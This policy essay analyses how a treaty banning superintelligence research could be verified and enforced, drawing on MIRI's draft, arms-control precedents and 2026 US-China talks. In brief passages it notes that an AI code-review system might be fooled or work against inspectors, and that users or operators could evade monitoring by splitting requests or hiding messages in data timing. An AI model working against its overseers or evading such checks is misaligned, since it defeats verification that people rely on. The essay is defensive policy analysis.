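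Few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors to six leading models and, allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, estimated that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, around a million work for the most relevant chip companies, and millions or tens of millions know at least the basics of AI. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of people who matter. Governments could keep track of that many people, but could hardly track tens of millions.

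Most of these people would probably stop if the research became a crime. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The size of the drop matters because it affects how much progress would slow. If the compute needed for a given capability now falls threefold each year, methods become a hundred times more efficient in a little over four years. If effort fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, the same gain would take about 42 years. It would take about 13 years if progress slowed only with the square root of effort.

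Neither figure accounts for research by AI systems, which Scher expects to be doing a substantial share of the work, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A government trying to cheat would then need chips but few skilled people, and it could run the AI researchers and their experiments in the same hidden data centre. The site would be harder to find because there would be fewer employees who might reveal it. Where inspectors have access, though, they could monitor AI systems far more closely than anyone would want them to monitor people, and they could use AI to read code that would take human inspectors years.

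### Finding secret projects

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify a research ban. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves to the inspectors, five for checking declared chips, and three for limiting the spread of knowledge. Five of the 28, such as teaching researchers the rules, would make compliance more likely but are not verification in the usual sense. He puts most faith in whistleblowers and intelligence agencies for finding covert projects.

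Whistleblowers need a safe way to report and a reason to take the risk. The draft by Scher and colleagues follows the example of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Under the draft, governments would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and companies couldn't enforce confidentiality agreements against them.

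Relying on insiders to report violations works best against large projects. If each person who knows about a project has a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it (an invented figure), independently of the others, then a project with 200 people has an 87 per cent chance of being exposed within a year, while one with ten people has a chance of about 10 per cent.

Intelligence agencies would start with the people and organisations most able to break the rules. They could intercept messages, recruit informants, and track chip purchases and unusual hiring. Publications, or a lack of them, can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A lack of publications would be weaker evidence under an AI treaty, because a ban on publishing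 restricted research would also stop compliant researchers from publishing.

Inspectors could also interview researchers or search their offices and computers. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search might find records of banned work. Scher suggests that an international judge approved by the host country could issue the warrants. This would make it harder for a government to warn its own laboratories, and would protect the laboratories from foreign inspectors who overreached. Some of his other suggestions look much weaker, such as using lie detectors, which he acknowledges are not scientifically established as reliable for screening.

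### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which permits peaceful research, is the closest precedent for a ban of this kind without inspections. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed biological weapons under cover of a civilian drug and vaccine business. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the matter the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders had no right to inspect the site. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. President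 Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. If each had had a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it, several hundred would have done so every year, but it took some fifteen years for a senior scientist to come forward. Many of the employees knew only their own part of the work, and few could travel abroad. AI researchers in open countries are in a very different position, but a government that meant to cheat could impose Soviet conditions on the few hundred people it needed, and offers of asylum wouldn't help them if they couldn't leave.

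*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) identifies three problems that have undermined verification of the Biological Weapons Convention and also apply to AI: both governments and private companies do the research, the ability to do it has spread around the world, and most of the technology also has peaceful uses. Large-scale AI work depends on chips that only a few factories can make, which would give inspectors an advantage they lack in biology, though this advantage largely disappears for small experiments.

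### The inspections nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors much stronger powers. Any member country can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country at short notice, and that country has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. Scher notes that no government has ever requested one.

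Syria was the obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up the stockpile it had declared, but chemical attacks continued. One in the town of Douma killed about 43 people in April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) later examined the possibility of such an inspection and called it "uncharted territory". The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which employs the inspectors, was still reporting on its readiness for a challenge inspection in July of last year. OPCW (2025) cites requests for such readiness from three successive review conferences.

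The evidence came out after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and its successor let inspectors in. OPCW (2026) describes a visit in January 2026 to a military base with undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. In May, inspectors working with the Syrian authorities reported dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

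Governments have understandable reasons not to demand inspections. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and appears to clear the accused. Demanding one may also provoke a demand for an inspection in return, or reveal how the accuser got its information. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that.

MIRI's draft also provides for challenge inspections. The accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, whereas a government can keep chemical weapons inspectors waiting for up to 108 hours after they arrive. Until the inspectors were admitted, officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving. This might stop someone from removing chips, but not from wiping the disks.

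The draft is weaker than the chemical convention in how it approves inspections. Its Executive Council could approve an inspection only if the United States and China both agreed. The two countries most able to build superintelligence in secret could therefore each veto inspections of their own territory. The draft also limits inspections to 20 per country per year. It would be better to let an inspection proceed unless a large majority objected, as the chemical convention does, but a council with only two members cannot form a large majority.

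### Checking known laboratories

Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would probably survive a research ban, because they could keep selling access to existing models. They would also still employ many of the people best able to break the ban, so the treaty would require them to declare themselves and accept monitoring.

AI research organisations might have auditors working in their offices full time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher and colleagues want American and Chinese auditors at selected organisations, where they could talk to staff, follow projects and ask to see records. But a handful of auditors can't read everything written at a company with thousands of programmers.

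Scher therefore proposes that an AI system review all the code at these companies. It could report any new training algorithm to the inspectors without showing them the code, which would protect trade secrets. The inspectors would still need to know that all the code had been reviewed. A programmer might also disguise a forbidden experiment well enough to fool the system, or the system might be unreliable or even work against the inspectors.

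A much cheaper measure is to require at least five employees from different parts of a company to regularly sign a statement that the company is doing no restricted research. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law passed in 2002, similarly requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. A company that was highly competent at cheating could get around the measure by keeping the signatories ignorant of the research. The statements may be useful mainly because they regularly force several people to decide whether to lie, and some might become whistleblowers instead.

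None of this prevents an employee from working on an idea at home. Scher mentions secure offices without personal devices and monitoring software on work computers. These would catch more violations, but they would make permitted work unpleasant. If a company's best people left as a result, fewer of them would be monitored.

### Keeping knowledge from spreading

A ban is easier to verify if fewer people have what they need to break it. Companies could guard their unpublished methods and training data, for example, and governments could stop them from releasing the weights of AI systems capable of research. Precedents include the American secrecy law on nuclear weapons and a 2013 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control group, to add hacking software to its list of controlled goods.

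Scher also considers preventing such systems from being built. A treaty might limit computer code to 5 per cent of a system's training data and require the finished system to score below a set level on tests of AI research. The tests are the weak point, because nobody can yet prove that a system lacks an ability, and one that fails may succeed once somebody finds a better way to use it.

These measures would probably delay a secret project rather than stop it. An important method may be simple enough to explain in a conversation, and Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state. He expects a group without access to the companies' secrets to work from public knowledge, perhaps several months behind the frontier. Once knowledge had leaked, its original holder couldn't tell from its own security measures how much progress others had made with it.

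### Checking declared chips

Someone who discovered a better training method on a few hidden chips would probably want to use it on a large cluster, and under the treaty nearly all large clusters would be under inspection. Scher therefore considers it especially valuable to review what these clusters train:

1. The developer submits the code for a training run.
2. Reviewers, probably using automated tools, compare its methods with those already known.
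3. Inspectors rerun part of the declared work to check that the developer really did what it claimed.
4. If they find an unfamiliar method that would advance frontier AI, they investigate where it came from.

This might catch secret research even if nobody had found the laboratory. It would also make that research less useful, since whoever did it couldn't apply it on the best hardware. But it wouldn't help against someone whose hidden cluster was large enough for both the research and the training.

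Inspectors would also have to monitor what existing AI systems were doing. A program could read users' requests and the systems' answers, and flag anything that looked like restricted research. Companies already screen for other prohibited uses this way, so extending the screening to AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign government that the screening covered every chip would be much harder. Users could also disguise a request, perhaps by dividing it into innocent-looking pieces.

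Inspectors might instead restrict the hardware. With the methods of 2025, chips needed much faster connections for training than for running finished systems. A cluster limited to slow cables could therefore still serve customers but would be poor at training. Alternatively, chips could be designed to run only models on an approved list. Copy protection for films and music works on the same principle, and people have repeatedly broken it.

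### Chips that nobody has declared

*How to Catch a GPU* divides the problem of verification by asking how a powerful set of chips might avoid control. (A GPU is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, distinguish three tasks for inspectors:

- They must prevent escape, which means ensuring that chips in monitored sites don't do forbidden work.
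- They must prevent uncontrolled acquisition, so that every new chip goes to a monitored site.
- They must detect hidden capacity, meaning existing chips that their owners haven't declared.

As methods improve, a violation takes less compute, so inspectors have to control smaller and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, call the level of compute at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They found that the eight sets of proposals they compared paid most attention to preventing escape, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first.

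Escape is the easier problem because inspectors know where the chips are. If they can't tell what a site is doing, they can switch it off. Acquisition is manageable for now because TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, governments could stop production altogether. (Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible, so they leave open whether any government would do this.)

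Smaller hidden sites are harder to recognise. The table describes hidden sites and gives the time each would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft allows, if it ran at half its peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building of this size | 28 hours |
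| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on something as small as a 12-metre container | 4 months |

A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but none of the smaller ones. There were only four smaller sites, so this is weak evidence for a precise boundary, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips relies on a single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a government could also make detection much harder by disguising a site. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

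Sales records provide another check. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Inspectors could probably trace many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. That would be enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

Satellites are already inadequate for checking compliance with MIRI's draft. A site of 1,000 H100s could complete the largest permitted training run every 12 days and might look like a hotel from above. The draft depends on informants, purchase records and intelligence to find such sites.

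The problem of hidden chips might diminish with time. AI chips typically last just a few years, and if inspectors controlled all new chips, they would only have to find those that already existed when the treaty began. But if methods kept improving threefold a year, the hidden stock would have to shrink by two-thirds every year just to keep its usefulness constant. Effective research restrictions would slow that improvement, making the search for hidden chips less urgent. Finding the chips would also make the restrictions easier to enforce.

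### When inspections threaten security

A government that intends to obey a treaty may still refuse inspections, because an inspector who can see that a military base contains no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Let τ be the chance that the monitoring state detects secret arming in a given period. If τ is too low, cheating is worthwhile, so the monitoring state won't trust the deal. The other state can raise τ by letting inspectors in, but they will also see more of its secrets. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has learned. A deal with inspections is possible only if

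τ_min ≤ τ_max,

where τ_min is the least transparency that deters cheating and τ_max is the most that the inspected state can safely allow. If one side needs a 60 per cent chance of detection and the other can safely permit only 40 per cent, no inspection system will satisfy both.

A treaty requires more transparency if a state could arm quickly, if the weapon would be decisive, or if the weapon resembles something civilian. All three are plausible for superintelligence. But a state can safely allow less transparency if it keeps other secrets in the same place, and a frontier data centre might hold a company's most valuable weights, its customers' data and military work.

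By 1996, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes and no longer had any of the forbidden weapons, although it planned to resume the programmes once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that the weapons were gone, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit large warships because spies could count them without any country having to open its military bases to inspectors.

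The conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets also helped to leave the Biological Weapons Convention without inspectors. Its parties spent more than six years negotiating a system of declarations and visits. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American military and commercial secrets.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This depends on their assumption that a state can prove its innocence by opening up enough. That may be true of missiles, but it is doubtful for AI research. A government could let inspectors go anywhere and still be unable to show that none of its citizens was running experiments on 16 chips, because it might not know itself.

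*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their argument to superintelligence and concludes that an agreement can succeed without a perfect balance between transparency and security. This is plausible if governments believe that a race would endanger them anyway, since they would then accept losing some secrets to avoid it. But many don't believe this yet. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) expected states to tolerate a smaller verification burden for AI than for nuclear weapons, because states considered AI a lower security priority, but it added that this might change as the dangers became more pressing.

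### Inspections that reveal less

Negotiators have often looked for ways to check one fact without revealing others. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors spent thirteen years stationed outside certain former missile factories, which they couldn't enter. They could weigh any vehicle big enough to carry a forbidden missile, and sometimes X-ray it. Inspectors outside a data centre could similarly measure its electricity use, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues doubt that these measurements would be enough to rule out forbidden work, since they give only some clues to what the chips are doing.

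The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a government to cover sensitive equipment, put away papers and log off computers before a challenge inspection. Inspectors can still take samples at a chemical plant, but the evidence at an AI laboratory is on the computers, so inspectors need a way to check them without reading everything they hold.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for checking compliance. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of all the data that passed. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint. It is impractical to reconstruct the data from the hash, but even a slight change to the data produces a different one.

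The inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the operator kept the data. Later, the inspectors could pick some of the hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would check whether the data matched the hashes and whether the declared work could have produced it, without showing the data to the inspectors. If one in a thousand of the operator's records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much data the centre handled.

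Each side also has to trust the device. The operator might hide messages in the exact timing of its data or in unused parts of the network's addressing information, so the device would overwrite both. The inspectors might smuggle out more than hashes, so a piece of optical glass would split off a copy of everything the cable carries to them, which the operator could monitor. The design has no chip that both governments must trust. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, but the secure facility and the methods for repeating the work exactly are separate problems.

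Even a perfect version of the device would only stop the results of secret work from leaving through the cables. An operator could still do the work inside, and a researcher could remember a new method and walk out with it. The device also has to be at the site, so it can't help with a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

MIRI's draft would use more automated checks at military and intelligence sites than at commercial ones, and give foreign inspectors less access. The United States and China would probably refuse to sign without a concession like this. But a government could most easily hide a forbidden project at these sites, so the automated checks would have to be most reliable where inspectors had the fewest other ways to confirm the results.

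## How states could be brought to join and to comply

A government would need a reason to join a treaty and keep to it even if inspectors could catch every violation. Whether it has one depends largely on how dangerous it thinks an AI race would be.

### A game with two states

Suppose that two equally matched states each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 40. If somebody reaches superintelligence safely, the winner gets 100 and the loser −100. A catastrophe gives both −1,000. The risk of catastrophe is p if one state races and half as high again, 1.5p, if both do. (All these numbers are invented.)

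A state's average payoff is then

- 40 if both hold back;
- 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, or 100 − 1,100p, if it races alone;
- −100(1 − p) − 1,000p, or −100 − 900p, if only the other state races;
- −1,500p if both race, since each is as likely to win as to lose.

| Risk from one racer | Both hold back | It races alone | Only the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 78 | −118 | −30 |
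| 10% | 40 | −10 | −190 | −150 |
| 20% | 40 | −120 | −280 | −300 |

At a 2 per cent risk, each state gains by racing whatever the other does. If the other holds back, racing brings a payoff of 78 instead of 40, and if the other races, it brings −30 instead of −118. Both therefore race and get −30, although each would have got 40 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because each state gains by breaking its promise even if it is certain the other will keep its own.

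At this level of risk, the task is enforcement. If punishment were certain, a penalty of more than 38 would make racing alone unattractive. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 76. It would also have to take effect before the violator built a working superintelligence, since punishing a state that had one might be impossible.

At 10 per cent, a state prefers to hold back if the other does (40 against −10), but it still prefers to race if the other races (−150 against −190). Neither wants to cheat on a working agreement. The task is now assurance, which means giving each state enough confidence that the other is holding back. The confidence it needs is

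(100 − 600p) / (40 + 500p),

which is 44 per cent at a risk of 10 per cent. At 6 per cent, where cheating has only just stopped being profitable, a state has to be 91 per cent sure of its rival. At 15 per cent it needs to be only 9 per cent sure. Enforcement gives way to assurance at a risk of about 5.5 per cent, and above 16.7 per cent a state would hold back even if its rival raced.

If one government puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent and the other puts it at 2 per cent, the less worried government will race, and the more worried one will race in response. To prevent this, both have to be alarmed, or somebody has to penalise the one that isn't. The level of risk at which they hold back also depends on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. If they give it a payoff of −10,000, each does best by holding back if the other does, even at a risk of only 0.6 per cent.

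In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, MIRI's researchers accept that a reckless state might proceed if it saw a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. In the game, racing alone at 5 per cent is also slightly better, bringing 45 instead of 40. The researchers believe that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and that a government that understood this would want a treaty out of fear for its own survival.

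Most experts are less certain. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. If AI came to outperform humans at every task, 38 per cent of them gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, and the rest gave a lower one. A government that listened to them could need either enforcement or assurance to comply.

MIRI's researchers also point out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders don't want to die. But it did build them, in defiance of international law. A treaty on superintelligence has to prevent anyone from building it.

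### Treaties that members want to keep

Because no world government punishes states for breaking their promises, the economist Scott Barrett studied self-enforcing treaties, which no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, given how the others would react. His *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) concludes that such a treaty can have many members when cooperation achieves little more than each country would achieve alone, but only a few when cooperation could achieve a great deal more.

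Suppose 100 identical countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 2.5, and each cut benefits every country by 1. Treaty members do whatever is best for them as a group. Two members wouldn't cut, because each cut would cost 2.5 and bring the pair only 2. Three members would, and each would gain 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one of them left, the other two would stop cutting, so the country that left would lose its 0.5. A fourth country would stay out, since joining would cost it 2.5 and add only 1 to its benefits. The treaty therefore stops at three members, even though every country would gain 97.5 if all 100 took part.

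If a cut cost 50.5, the treaty would need 51 members for cutting to be worthwhile, and it could keep all 51. But at that cost, each country would gain only 49.5 from universal cooperation.

Every cut in pollution helps a little, whereas one state that built a superintelligence could undo the restraint of all the others. Smallpox eradication, which Barrett discusses in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), was a problem more like this. The disease could return from any country that failed to eliminate it, so every country had to succeed, and each had good reason to do its part if the rest did. Richer countries and the World Health Organization helped the poorest ones, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. However, no government wanted to keep smallpox circulating, while several want the most powerful AI.

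As more states become able to race, it also becomes harder for each to be confident that all the others will hold back. If ten other states could build superintelligence and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so is 60 per cent. With twenty states it is 36 per cent, which is below the 44 per cent confidence that a state needed in the two-player game at a 10 per cent risk. A treaty is therefore easier to start while few countries have the necessary chips and skills.

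### How the Montreal Protocol gained its members

Barrett's favourite example of a successful treaty is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. In 2009 it and its parent convention became the first UN treaties that every member state had ratified. The protocol's negotiators used three tools to get countries to join.

Members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Members could exempt a country that obeyed the limits without joining, so the restrictions put pressure on countries to comply, not merely to sign.

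Limits on trade with non-members become stronger as membership grows. Suppose that staying out saves a country 10 but costs it 0.2 in lost trade for every member. It would stay out if there were 20 members, since it would lose 4, but join if there were 60, since it would lose 12. Once membership passes 50, each new member adds to the remaining outsiders' losses and gives them more reason to join, so every country may eventually do so.

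The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries that used little of the ozone-depleting chemicals ten extra years to comply. China and India still hesitated, because they expected their use to grow and didn't want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover the extra costs of switching to substitutes. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and promised up to $80 million more if large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

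The protocol took effect only after at least 11 parties, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. This meant that no country had to accept the limits while its main competitors remained free of them.

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been good but imperfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The episode shows that a powerful state may correct a violation without being forced to. But scientists found this violation by measuring the air, and a secret AI training run can't be detected that way.

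The ozone problem was also easier to solve by treaty. The US government estimated that cutting the chemicals would benefit the country far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same, and chemical companies could sell substitutes. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares the market for the banned chemicals, worth about $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of about $4 trillion. These figures measure different things, and Scher himself suggests that the AI industry is perhaps about 30 times larger. Even so, many more people stand to lose money from an AI treaty.

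### What an AI treaty could offer or withhold

MIRI's draft treaty uses trade limits much as the Montreal Protocol does. It would deny non-members large clusters of AI chips and the factories to make the chips, so a government that wanted a large data centre would have to join and accept inspections.

Chip controls would put heavy pressure on a country that imports its chips, much less on China, and hardly any on the United States. Scher and colleagues therefore expect the two powers to agree first and then attract nearly everyone else. The two could use chip controls to help recruit other countries, but would need other reasons to agree themselves.

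The draft's supporters would also offer states benefits, and Scher and colleagues suggest security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. Their model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. It has 191 parties by their count. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, while North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal, and then built them. Four exceptions in more than half a century is a good record for an arms treaty, but the same record would be disastrous for a treaty on superintelligence if a single exception could kill everyone.

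Access to AI could be a stronger incentive to join than access to nuclear power, because almost every government and company can use AI. But a country would have to trust that the members wouldn't later cut it off in an unrelated dispute. A promise of service from data centres in several countries would reassure it more than one that depended on the goodwill of the United States or China.

Individuals need reasons to comply, as governments do. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists had little or no income, and some might have sold their skills. The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994, paid them to do peaceful research. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar scheme for AI researchers who lose their jobs because of a treaty. Paying the 5,000 or so technical staff of the leading companies a million dollars each per year would cost $5 billion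 annually, which is expensive for a jobs programme but modest for a treaty that affects such a large industry. The payments would also make researchers easier to keep track of.

A minimum membership rule needs more care than it did for ozone. The United States has so much of the world's AI computing power that a treaty might reach a two-thirds threshold without China, so the rule would have to name both countries. But naming too many countries could keep the treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because all 44 listed states must ratify it first, and several haven't. A short list of the states that could build superintelligence within a few years would protect members from being undercut without giving dozens of governments a veto.

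### From sanctions to force

If a state stays out or cheats and offers don't change its mind, Scher and colleagues set out increasingly severe responses:

1. Members cut off the supply of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties and try to stop smuggling.
2. They restrict trade, freeze assets, deny visas or ask the UN Security Council to act.
3. As a last resort, they take "Protective Actions", which include hacking the project to sabotage it, seizing its chips, and destroying chips or buildings by military force.

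In an emergency, a member could attack without first trying the milder measures. It would need credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or was about to start. The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, as soon as security allowed. The draft forbids using an attack to annex territory or change a government. Other members promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation, and not to retaliate.

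These rules improve on threats of sabotage made without a treaty. A government would know in advance what could lead to an attack and how to end one, and the United States and China would be on the same side against a third country. MIRI's researchers argue that even a leader who didn't believe in the danger would hesitate to defy a coalition that did, provided its members had made their intentions clear.

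The rules don't give anyone much control over a powerful attacker. A single member can decide to strike, and the Executive Council reviews the decision only afterwards, when the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. If either power cheated, the other would be left with roughly the same threats it has today.

The legal basis is doubtful too. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but a foreign training run isn't obviously an attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council condemned it unanimously. A group of states can't change this by signing a treaty, because Article 103 gives the Charter priority over other agreements. A state outside the treaty also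 hasn't promised not to retaliate. Security Council authorisation would solve the legal problem, but Russia, France and Britain could each veto it.

Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, warns that measures against one existential risk can create another, including war. The game gives a rough idea of how much risk of war a government might accept. Suppose that a rival is racing, that an attack would certainly stop it, and that a major war would be as bad as a catastrophe. A state that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent gets −150 if it races too. If it attacks, it gets 40 unless war follows, so attacking is better if the chance of war is below about 18 per cent. At a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, the limit is 7 per cent. A threat to attack is therefore more credible when the government making it fears AI more and the target is less able to fight back. Nuclear powers would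 be the hardest to deter, and they include the states most likely to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for Protective Actions, but the bombings of Iraq and Iran also show that force can leave outsiders knowing less about what the target is doing. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998 to weaken its ability to make forbidden weapons, although Iraq no longer had any. Inspectors left just before the bombing and didn't return for almost four years. Outsiders also lost some of their knowledge of Iran's activities when it was bombed in 2025. An AI treaty depends heavily on such knowledge, so its members should be reluctant to use force even when they are strong enough to get away with it.

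Sanctions are less dangerous but work slowly. The Security Council began imposing them on Iran in 2006, and Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. Nine years may have been tolerable for uranium enrichment, but a state with thousands of hidden chips could probably finish a forbidden training run before sanctions did any noticeable damage.

### What the United States and China have agreed

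No government has proposed anything like MIRI's enforcement system. In late September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The fact sheet contains no limit on research and doesn't define an incident. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to The Tribune. Afterwards he said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

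Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the American aims for the AI dialogue with China in a speech on 10 November, according to prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstandings. But he said "we should harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences, and he expected them to keep competing.

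Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's written account of the meeting, reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks, so that AI "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, not for AI in particular.

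On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments recorded in writing that Xi and President Biden wanted humans to keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers far more military decisions but commits China to much less, because it rests on one American official's description.

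Trump announced the "joint guardrails" the same day. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Nobody has explained what the guardrails are, when officials will negotiate them or how they would apply. At the same press conference Trump promised to keep pushing for new data centres. In Shenzhen that week he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI.

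Neither government accepts that AI development should slow down. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Xi speaks of human control, but The Tribune observes that China has conceded nothing on capability. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. He says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Similarly, each state in the game has good reason to race if it thinks it can win and sees little danger.

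None of this is binding law. Treaties are normally written agreements that states intend to be legally binding, and a fact sheet is one government's summary for the press. An oral promise can occasionally bind a state, as in 1974, when the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the term "guardrails" is far vaguer than France's commitment, which specified what it would stop doing.

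An informal channel can lead to firmer obligations. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they signed an agreement requiring each to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might cause a nuclear detonation. An AI channel could develop in the same way once the two sides had agreed on which incidents to report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to VOA that they would start with incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

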